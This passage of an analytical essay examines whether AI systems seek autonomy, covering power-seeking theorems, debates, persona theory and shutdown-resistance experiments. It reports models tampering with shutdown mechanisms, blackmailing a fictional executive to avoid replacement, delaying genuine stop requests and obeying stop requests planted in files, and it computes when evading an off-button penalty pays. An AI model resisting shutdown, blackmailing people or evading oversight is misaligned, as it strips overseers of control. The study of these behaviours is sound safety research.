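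This refutes the claim that random goals always favour survival, but an ordinary shutdown is more like the choice between shutdown and the rooms than like Russian roulette. An agent that lets people switch it off permanently gives up all its later choices. Gallow's example is more relevant when resisting shutdown is dangerous, or when an agent could gain many new options by doing something that might destroy it.

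Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

### Tarsney's lotteries

Tarsney tries to rescue part of the claim that agents seek power by default. He assigns utilities to a finite set of at least three final outcomes and calls a utility function random if it is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be *symmetric*, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes a utility function's probability. It must be *regular*, so that every region of possible utility functions, however small, has a nonzero probability. And it must give zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes, because such an agent would have no goals. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not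 assume that the utilities are independent.

He measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2 to an agent. In a weak position, it cannot affect the probabilities, which are 1/3 each, so its expected utility is about 0.57. In a stronger position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. It would raise the probability of the outcome worth 1, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.675.

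The stronger position is better for every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes. The agent can still get the original lottery by choosing at random which outcome to favour, but it can also shift the probabilities towards whichever outcomes it prefers. Tarsney proves that a random agent is certain to prefer a position that is stronger in this sense. If the stronger position keeps all the old lotteries but adds only some new ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.

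Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, because it can't influence anything. If it had survived, it could have got the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power and usually more. He says this involves some idealisation. If Gallow's Sia cares about the difference between being dead and being alive but idle, surviving would not preserve the lottery that death offered.

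Resisting shutdown also differs from surviving without losing any other options. If the museum's agent locks the off-button, it can no longer bring about the future in which it left the button alone and the staff kept trusting it. Locking the button and leaving it alone therefore each include some lotteries that the other does not. Tarsney accepts that in most real choices, each action closes off something that another would leave open.

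Counting lotteries without regard to which outcomes they involve doesn't fix this, because a position can offer more lotteries and still be no more attractive. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to outcomes A, B and C. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Compared with going up, both lotteries only move probability from A to B. An agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make an agent more likely to go down.

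### Why power ranks only some options

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of goal. With four outcomes, they work like this:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- The agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

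An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, compared with 5/6 if it makes one of the good outcomes more likely. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected utility is only 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome, but 1/2 if it makes its favourite more likely.

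We could know nothing about which outcomes an agent likes and still know whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and others in which nearly all are hard to please. To predict which position agents will prefer, we therefore need to know something about the shape of their goals.

The problem becomes less serious as an agent gets closer to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any expected utility maximiser with that ability could get its best outcome, so it would no longer matter whether it was easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because a small change in the available probabilities changes expected utility only slightly.

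So much power can also justify greater risks. If a failed attempt to gain power would leave the earlier agent with the worst of its three outcomes (worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2), it would accept up to about a 23% chance of failure to move from the weak position to the stronger one. It would accept up to about 54% to gain absolute power, which is worth 1 to it. An agent that already expected a result worth 0.95 would accept only about 6%, so not every agent would take a risky chance at absolute power.

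Tarsney thinks the argument would predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power has downsides. He also points out that one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Likewise, an AI system could have great power in his sense because its creators followed its advice, but giving that advice would not be seeking autonomy.

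### Comparing the assumptions

| | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent values | The states it visits | Whole worlds, including how it acted | Final outcomes |
| How goals vary | Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | Values are independent and symmetric around the same average | No outcome is favoured, no region of utility functions is ruled out and total indifference has probability zero |
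| Result about stopping | Patient agents usually avoid shutdown if they could settle elsewhere | No general bias towards survival, but some towards keeping desires and having later choices | Survival is favoured if the survivor could still bring about the lottery that death offers |
| Main weakness as a prediction | It depends on how we divide the world into states | It depends on which decision the agent faces | It leaves many pairs of options unranked |

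All three ways of varying goals treat the possible outcomes alike before we learn anything about the agent. This is a sensible way to represent ignorance, but a poor model of how people build AI systems. Suppose the museum wants ten photographs in date order. There are 3,628,800 ways to arrange them, so an agent with random preferences between the arrangements would have less than a one in three million chance of liking date order best. The museum would return an agent that put them in the wrong order. If the agent puts them in date order every night, its goals almost certainly weren't drawn at random.

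Random goals also lack the patterns that real goals have. If we know that Gallow's Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, we still can't predict whether she would like a world with a million and one. A trained system, by contrast, usually treats similar situations in similar ways, which is why training on some examples affects its behaviour on others. Gallow assumes random sampling for the sake of argument, but he thinks it fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely than chance to want to do that task.

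However, a test mainly gives information about what it tests. An agent that only wants to put the museum's photographs in order would produce the same catalogue as one that also wants to keep running. If nobody had ever tried to stop the agent partway through, the museum could check the catalogue every morning for a year and still not know which one it had. That doesn't make the two equally likely, since training may have made one much more likely than the other.

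Assuming that goals are drawn uniformly at random can overestimate the danger. Suppose developers make 97% of their agents accept shutdown, and the other 3% have random goals in the three-room example. The probability that an agent prefers to carry on is then 0.03 × 3/4, or about 2%, compared with 75% if every agent's goals were drawn uniformly.

The 75% figure can also understate the danger. The museum's original agent cared only about finishing the catalogue, as its designers intended. If locking the button had no downside, every agent with that goal would lock it. Developers who reward their systems for completing long tasks might unintentionally produce similar agents.

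## How different kinds of mind come by their motives

A mind's origins may tell us something about what it wants, because real minds do not get their goals at random. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that natural selection built those two goals into even the simplest nervous systems. Since AI systems did not evolve this way, they conclude that AI has no survival instinct and that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

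Zador and LeCun also doubt that intelligence makes animals domineering. Elephants and orangutans are both highly intelligent, but female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. The males sometimes fight over females, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone. But an animal that doesn't want to dominate others may still want its freedom, as an orangutan might if it ignored its neighbours but tried to get out of its cage.

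Bostrom, Zador and LeCun agree that intelligence does not determine motives. Zador and LeCun infer that people can give a machine a safe goal, while Bostrom infers that a machine could have almost any goal, including one that nobody intended. He adds that many harmless goals would give it a reason to resist interference. The shared premise can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether people will succeed in choosing the goal and what the goal would lead the machine to do.

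### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument that the article started among AI researchers. In it, Stuart Russell described a simple robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot's best policy is to press it, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody gave it any fear or ambition.

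LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's goal, as they would to build a car without brakes. If the safeguards failed, people could add new ones or build a second machine to neutralise the first. Zador objected that killing people is risky because other people would retaliate. A robot too powerful to worry about retaliation could protect itself in gentler ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

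Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Such a robot would also be a clear case of autonomy-seeking. Zador gives a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but in his alternative people still can't control it.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he ran AI research, had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks. He meant this as an example of people correcting a bad goal. Russell thought it supported his own side, because a large company had given a powerful system the wrong goal. Facebook could make the correction partly because its software did nothing to prevent it. The dispute is about whether more capable systems would try to prevent such corrections.

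The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, LeCun and Zador were not offering a guarantee. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody had realised they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it. These probabilities may differ greatly between machines that acquire their goals in different ways.

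### Three ways to predict a mind's motives

Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting the motives of a mind that nobody has built yet: competent design, inheritance from a copied brain, and instrumental reasons that many goals share. He expects the third to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice such reasons.

Zador and LeCun rely on competent design. But two of these methods can apply to the same machine and lead to conflicting predictions. A designer who wants an obedient coffee robot might successfully give it the goal of fetching coffee, and that goal might give it a reason to disobey.

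Bostrom lists "at least" three methods for predicting motives, and he uses a fourth when he predicts that aliens would care about food and injury. He asks what natural selection would have favoured, which is the obvious method for a mind that nobody designed.

### Aliens and wild animals

Natural selection favours creatures that stay alive long enough to reproduce, so we should expect intelligent aliens to value their survival and to resist anyone who tried to confine them. Bostrom adds that members of a social species might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputations. An alien with no creators could not seek autonomy in the strict sense, but it could if people bred or kept it.

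The evidence comes from one planet, where all known life is related. Even here, selection does not always favour an individual's survival. A honeybee dies after stinging an intruder, and a female praying mantis may eat the male after mating. Such behaviour can spread if it helps relatives or offspring enough. An alien species that lived like bees might therefore include individuals that accepted death for the colony, though the colony would presumably defend itself.

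The prediction could also fail if the aliens had redesigned themselves. A species with advanced genetic engineering might have removed its own fear of death thousands of years before we met it. We could then infer little about what it wanted now from the fact that it had evolved.

Wild animals fit the prediction well, although their motives are simpler. A fox in a trap struggles because it is frightened and in pain, and it needs no long-term plan to do so. Most wild animals do little of the instrumental reasoning that worries Bostrom, but they still resist control.

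### Domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use the common biological definition of domestication, which is human control over an animal's reproduction. On this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have much more control. They have usually bred from friendly dogs, and owners often put down dogs that attack people.

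The best-known experiment of this kind began in Siberia in 1959 under the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev. Researchers took silver foxes from fur farms and bred only the tamest in each generation. Over the following decades, many of the foxes came to seek out human company, while a second line bred for aggression stayed hostile. The experiment is good evidence that selection can change how animals respond to people. However, the researchers selected foxes for how they reacted to an approaching person, not for how they reacted to a threat to their lives.

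In his essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs are far more docile than their wild ancestors but still kick and fight when people try to slaughter them. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed their desire to survive. He contrasts them with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and recommends cuts from its own shoulder. He suggests that AI developers should perhaps aim for the cow's degree of submission, so that a machine never resists being switched off or reprogrammed.

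Farmers never needed a cow that wanted to be slaughtered, since one that walked calmly into the truck was good enough. AI developers may settle for something similar if they select systems that are pleasant to work with. The result would also depend on which traits they selected for, just as breeders have produced both fighting dogs and spaniels. Boudry and Friederich say that an army could domesticate AI weapons, in the sense of fully controlling which ones it built and copied, while selecting the most lethal. A domesticated mind may therefore be dangerous, and it may not stay domesticated if people lose control of its reproduction.

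### Copies of human brains

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so predictions about emulations have to start from what we know about people. Most people value both their lives and their freedom, so a faithful copy probably would too. Bostrom thinks it might keep some of the original person's motives even after engineers made it far more intelligent, though errors in copying, running or enhancing the emulation could change them. An error could make the emulation easier to control by removing the person's fear of death, or harder to control by removing her trust in other people.

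Emulating an obedient person would help less than it seems. A loyal civil servant may have followed instructions for thirty years, but she was paid, went home in the evenings and could resign. Her emulation might be unpaid, always at work and unable to resign, so her record would be weak evidence of how she would behave as software that somebody else owned.

Emulations would also be subject to selection. A company might emulate 100 volunteers, run each of them for a month and make 10,000 copies of the one who complained least. This could produce a very cooperative workforce, but all the copies would have much the same breaking point. If something made one copy decide to escape, the others might well decide the same in the same situation.

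### Agents trained by reward

Some systems learn from reward alone, with no human examples to imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, mention neural networks that began with random settings and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. They see these networks as proof that goal-directed behaviour can arise without any human character behind it. Of the existing kinds of AI, such networks come closest to both Bostrom's inhuman mind and the machine without animal drives that Zador and LeCun describe.

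A system trained by reward can be expected to do whatever increased its reward in training, whether or not its designers thought of it. Suppose a delivery robot gets one point for each parcel it delivers. It could deliver 20 parcels an hour on a short route, but a supervisor there stops it for half of every hour, so it earns only 10 points an hour. On a longer route that avoids her, it earns 14. Training will teach the robot to take the longer route, even if it has no concept of a supervisor.

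The robot is like the dog that slips its collar, because it would take the short route if nobody stopped it there. It learned to avoid control because being stopped reduced its reward. Nobody gave it a desire for freedom, and it did not inherit one from ancestors who needed it. The prediction would fail if stoppages did not affect the reward, or if the robot had learned to value something else that usually went with reward, as the system in the earlier example did when it collected keys instead of opening chests.

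A chess program seems to be a counterexample, but it is weak evidence about systems that can act outside the game. Boudry notes in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (2026) that no chess engine will resist being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. The engine can't resist, because its only actions are moves on the board, and none of them affects the power supply.

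### Language models and the characters they learn

Language models are the main test of Bostrom's claim that an AI can be far less human in its motives than an alien. Nobody has refuted the claim that such an AI is possible, and a superhuman Go program may already be an example. But Bostrom also expected a sand-counting AI to be easier to build than one with human-like values. Developers of general-purpose systems have so far found something closer to the reverse, since training models to predict human text also gave them human-like dispositions.

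Marks and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose a model has to continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To predict what David will do, the model has to represent what he wants. It learns from enormous numbers of documents to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, that training mostly refines the Assistant character, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

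Some odd mistakes fit this account. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Probably nobody trained the model to claim it owned a blazer, but a human shopkeeper might well say something similar.

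The characters a model learns also include machines. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that its later training had rewarded this goal. They think the model chose a plausible secret for an AI character. Philosophers invented the paperclip maximiser to illustrate a mind with inhuman motives, and it is now a stock figure in the human writing that models learn from.

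A language model might acquire a motive for autonomy by imitating people, who usually want to be free, or by imitating what people have written about machines that want to be free. Heylighen's view that models absorb people's ordinary values covers the first case better than the second.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or described intelligent non-human characters in a negative way. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations for one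 model and well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The bad option would usually serve many different goals an AI might have, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources.

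The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
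| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect and bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to new situations. Removing discussion of AI helped, but less than adding good examples. If the main problem were that models were trained on too many stories about evil robots, we might have expected removing that discussion to help more.

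The effect of the good examples also lasted. After all the models had received the same further training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model that had read extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to remove. They report that other ways of adding bad examples caused a lasting increase in bad choices, so this result may depend on the details of the training.

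The percentages do not measure how strongly the models wanted autonomy. The researchers presented every pair of answers in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the bad action about half the time. The 45% figure is close to that, which suggests the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference either way. A score of 9% is much less likely to occur by chance. The models were also small and only chose between written answers, and Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring what a model predicts an AI assistant would do.

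### Whether the character is all there is

Boudry argues in Human Progress that language models have no real desire to survive. In one simulation, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to replace it. Boudry attributes the threat to role-play, arguing that the scenario was full of hints pointing to blackmail and the model continued the story in the obvious way. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a story about a rogue AI will produce rogue-AI text, just as it would produce romantic text in a romance.

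This may be a good description of the model's motive, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. A system that sends a real threat to stop people replacing it is seeking autonomy by the definition used here, whether it fears deletion or is playing a character who does. Boudry accepts much of this. He thinks the ability to take on such roles is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

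If the character explains everything a model does, developers only need to give the Assistant good motives, though they may still easily get this wrong. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious character would slip flaws into someone's code, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a character. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the model does not develop these wider signs of malice.

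A language model may portray its Assistant character as resentful if that character believes people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work without its consent. The Assistant might then sabotage its developer, as a resentful person might. Training the model to deny that it has moral status could also backfire. The model might infer that the Assistant believes it deserves moral consideration and is lying, perhaps because its developer forced it to, and might portray it as resentful for that reason. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but it describes how a machine without human drives could develop a humanlike grievance.

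Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the model has motives beyond those of the character it plays. At one extreme, they describe a view on which the model is an alien creature that only pretends to be the Assistant and might stop pretending. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no motives of its own. An intermediate possibility is that training teaches the model a simple rule for switching between characters. For example, a company that rewarded its model for keeping users talking might get a system that switched characters until the user was hooked, even though none of the characters wanted to hook the user.

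One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can influence text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the rest of an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If the coin landed heads, Claude would work out the odds of a dice roll, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Other pairs of tasks showed the same tendency, but the version of the model without the later training usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

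Marks and colleagues do not think results like this decide between the views, and they are uncertain whether the account based on characters will become less complete. If companies greatly expand training by reward, a system will have more opportunity to learn goals that no character had, but Marks and colleagues find it plausible that the account will stay as useful as it has been. They add that such training grew substantially in 2025 and that they did not notice the account becoming less useful, though they did not measure this.

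### Groups of agents

A group can resist control even if none of its members would do so alone. Suppose the museum's cataloguing agent accepts being switched off, but works alongside another agent that restarts crashed programs. If the staff stop the first agent and the second mistakes this for a crash, it will restart the first by accident. But if the second agent knows that the staff stopped the first and restarts it anyway to keep the work on schedule, it is seeking autonomy on the group's behalf.

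Bostrom notes that agents able to change their own goals, and to let others see the change, could use this ability to enforce deals with one another. A group might agree to protect any member that people tried to shut down, or just as easily to report any member that tried to escape. We can't tell which it has agreed to just from seeing its members cooperate.

If programs exchanged memories and skills as freely as Bostrom imagines, the staff would also have trouble deciding what to switch off. Stopping one program might have almost no effect, because others could still have its memories and skills.

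Companies offer some evidence about groups, because they pursue goals their members may not share. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun calls companies and governments superhuman entities that people have long controlled through laws, although he admits this occasionally fails. Russell replies that nobody can switch off Facebook's platform, because it operates inside a corporation designed to make a profit. Both descriptions seem fair, since laws restrain companies fairly well in ordinary business, but closing a large company is much harder than fining it.

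### Whether AI will stay domesticated

Hendrycks thinks selection will make AI systems selfish regardless of where their first motives come from. As Boudry and Friederich present his argument, it starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions. Natural selection occurs if individuals differ, if the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and if offspring resemble their parents. AI systems differ, some are more successful, and developers reuse features of the successful ones in later systems. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to have the same effect on AI systems.

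Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that spaniels, which people breed, do too. The conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. Selfishness tends to result from *blind* selection, in which whatever survives gets copied. When people with foresight decide what to copy, the outcome depends on what they want. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. Engineers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large jumps, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild.

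One objection is that an intelligent system might realise what people were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich rightly reply that the system would need to be selfish already, so this can't explain where selfishness comes from. But a system could get its first reason to hide something from its task or from a character in its training data, and selection would then favour the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich say their argument does not rule out catastrophes caused by deception, only the claim that natural selection would be to blame.

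In Human Progress, Boudry extends the case to Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about instrumental reasons. He thinks people imagine machines with goals like those of animals, which last a lifetime and apply in every situation. In his view, designers should instead give AI systems temporary, conditional goals, such as doing a task only while running and always subject to further instructions. They could also set a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

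Such a rule works only if somebody detects the resistance. For the museum's agent in the earlier example, leaving the off-button alone was worth 7 and locking it was worth 9.4. If the staff give it zero whenever they discover the lock, the agent will still do better to lock the button as long as the chance of discovery is less than about 26%. Boudry's advice about goals is sensible, but he does not show that designers will succeed in following it. His claim that today's language models are completely indifferent to interruption also needs testing on models in the middle of long tasks.

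Competition could make developers less careful about what they select. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, and expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and courts make those airlines pay damages. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed.

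Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand less about how it works. They compare AI developers to farmers before modern genetics, who bred crops by trial and error and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. But competition makes a product safer only if somebody can see the danger and has a reason to avoid it. People soon notice when potatoes make them ill, whereas a customer might use an AI agent for years without learning that it would resist being replaced, and might prefer it to its rivals because it was persistent in finishing its work.

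Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use have a habit that makes them hard to remove, and that this habit leads people to copy them 10% more often than other agents in each round of copying. After 50 rounds, these agents will make up about 54% of the total. If developers delete 15% of them in every round, their share will instead fall below 0.04% over the same period. To make the share shrink, developers have to delete more than about 9% of these agents in each round.

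The deletion rate of AI systems could fall to almost zero outside human control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, made varied copies and competed for computing power, they would undergo the blind selection that Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich agree that the survivors would probably resist being switched off, and Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI.

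Boudry and Friederich consider it plausible that highly intelligent systems that escaped would plan their own development. Selection would then no longer be blind, but this would not bring back domestication, because the systems would choose their successors by their own standards. Obedience to people would survive only if the systems happened to value it.

The table compares the kinds of mind by the four sources of autonomy-seeking.

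| Kind of mind | Valuing survival or freedom for its own sake | Instrumental reasons | Imitation | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved aliens | Likely, unless they have redesigned themselves | Likely if they plan ahead | Of their own kind, not of humans | Blind selection usually favours survival |
| Wild animals | Strong desire to survive | Weak in most species | Minor | Blind selection usually favours survival |
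| Domesticated animals | Still present, even in docile breeds | Weak in most species | Minor | Breeders usually favour docility, but escaped animals return to blind selection |
| Human brain emulations | Likely, through inheritance | As strong as in the original person, or stronger after enhancement | Inherited habits matter more | Owners could copy the most compliant people |
| Agents trained by reward | Only if training happens to produce it | Likely if being stopped reduces reward and they can prevent it | None | Developers keep the agents that score well |
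| Language models | Possible as a trait of the Assistant | Possible, especially in long tasks | The most distinctive source, from both people and fictional machines | Developers can favour docility, but competition or uncontrolled copying could favour persistence |
| Groups of agents | Depends on the members | One member may protect another's work | Members may copy one another | Groups that replace lost members last longer |

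## What current AI systems do when told to stop

Since 2025, researchers have tested what language models do when someone tries to switch them off mid-task. These tests measure *shutdown resistance*, which is behaviour that prevents or delays shutdown. A model can resist by accident, for instance because it misunderstands the shutdown notice, so not every case is autonomy-seeking. But the tests involve existing systems, unlike the theorems about most possible goals.

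### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment is reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026). They gave thirteen models maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did so by tampering with the shutdown mechanism, which clearly reduces people's ability to stop a system.

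*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt them.

Schlatter and colleagues then strengthened the instructions. When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". At that rate, an office that ran 500 such jobs a day would still see about ten cases of resistance.

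In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated whether the models resisted shutdown only because they were unsure which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test but told the models that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else, and that they should accept it by continuing to request the next problem. Without the second clarification, a model might have stopped requesting problems in an attempt to obey. Thorstad reports that these clarifications eliminated the resistance in all three models tested: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied when they learned that a more capable system would replace them.

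Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran another test in which the shutdown notice arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. If they had been trying to survive, finishing the maths should have made no difference.

Like Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Schlatter and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to the incomplete task, as their title indicates, and do not claim that the models fear death. It is still unclear how reliably clear instructions prevent this resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

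Neither result contradicts Omohundro or Bostrom. A model that disables a shutdown to finish its maths is like the museum's agent, which locked its off-button to finish the catalogue. Clear instructions work like the scruple in that example, except that Rajamanoharan and Nanda could add the scruple with a few sentences. If that worked for every model and every task, the problem would be much easier than Omohundro expected.

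### Threats at a fictional company

The blackmail that Boudry attributes to role-play comes from a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who tested 16 models. Each model had to infer from fictional emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options. Telling the models not to do this made it less common but did not eliminate it.

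In one version of their experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still used blackmail. This counts against the view that models resist only to finish their work, because the replacement would have continued that work.

The models gave various reasons. Some argued that because they had served the company well, shutting them down would harm it. Others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities, and a few simply wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspect that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion about the set-up all contributed.

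Role-play is also a possible explanation, because an ordinary inbox rarely contains exactly one secret that could stop a shutdown on the day of the shutdown. A model might also infer from this that nothing real was at stake.

### Interruptions during ordinary work

More recent studies use routine office and programming tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) started with recordings of AI agents fixing software bugs, agents doing command-line tasks, and real developers working with an agent. They cut each recording off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six wordings of the request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from its operator.

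The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line jobs and 1.4% on developer sessions, or about 1,200 times in all. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, had the highest rate, at 11.7% on command-line jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests in each setting, but no model complied every time.

Some of the failures to stop were fairly innocent. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions, the model wrote that it would stop but chose the action for postponing. On the command-line jobs, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, but few of those models checked its signature.

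Other failures are harder to excuse because the model had already learned that the request was genuine. These made up about 61% of failures in the developer sessions. In one test on a bug fix, Kimi K3 confirmed a shutdown request and then asked for a delay because it had finished the repair but not submitted it, much as an employee might stop to save her work during a fire drill. When Kimi was told in another request that its budget was nearly used up and that it must stop at once, it decided to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out.

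When Biyani and colleagues ran the test without signatures, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line jobs rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. They then hid false shutdown requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files that the agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none. If a stranger can stop a model, it is not fully under its creators' direction either.

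Most of this was disobedience rather than autonomy-seeking. A model that ignored the request delayed the shutdown, but its operator could still have cut the power. The models also had no chance to prevent the request from being sent. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks on a simulated computer. Each task could be done by an official procedure or by a shortcut, which broke the rules in most versions. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before its machine was decommissioned. It could ask for an extension, or it could interfere with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running. Not every shortcut was a form of autonomy-seeking. In another task, the shortcut was to take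 credits from a different team's budget.

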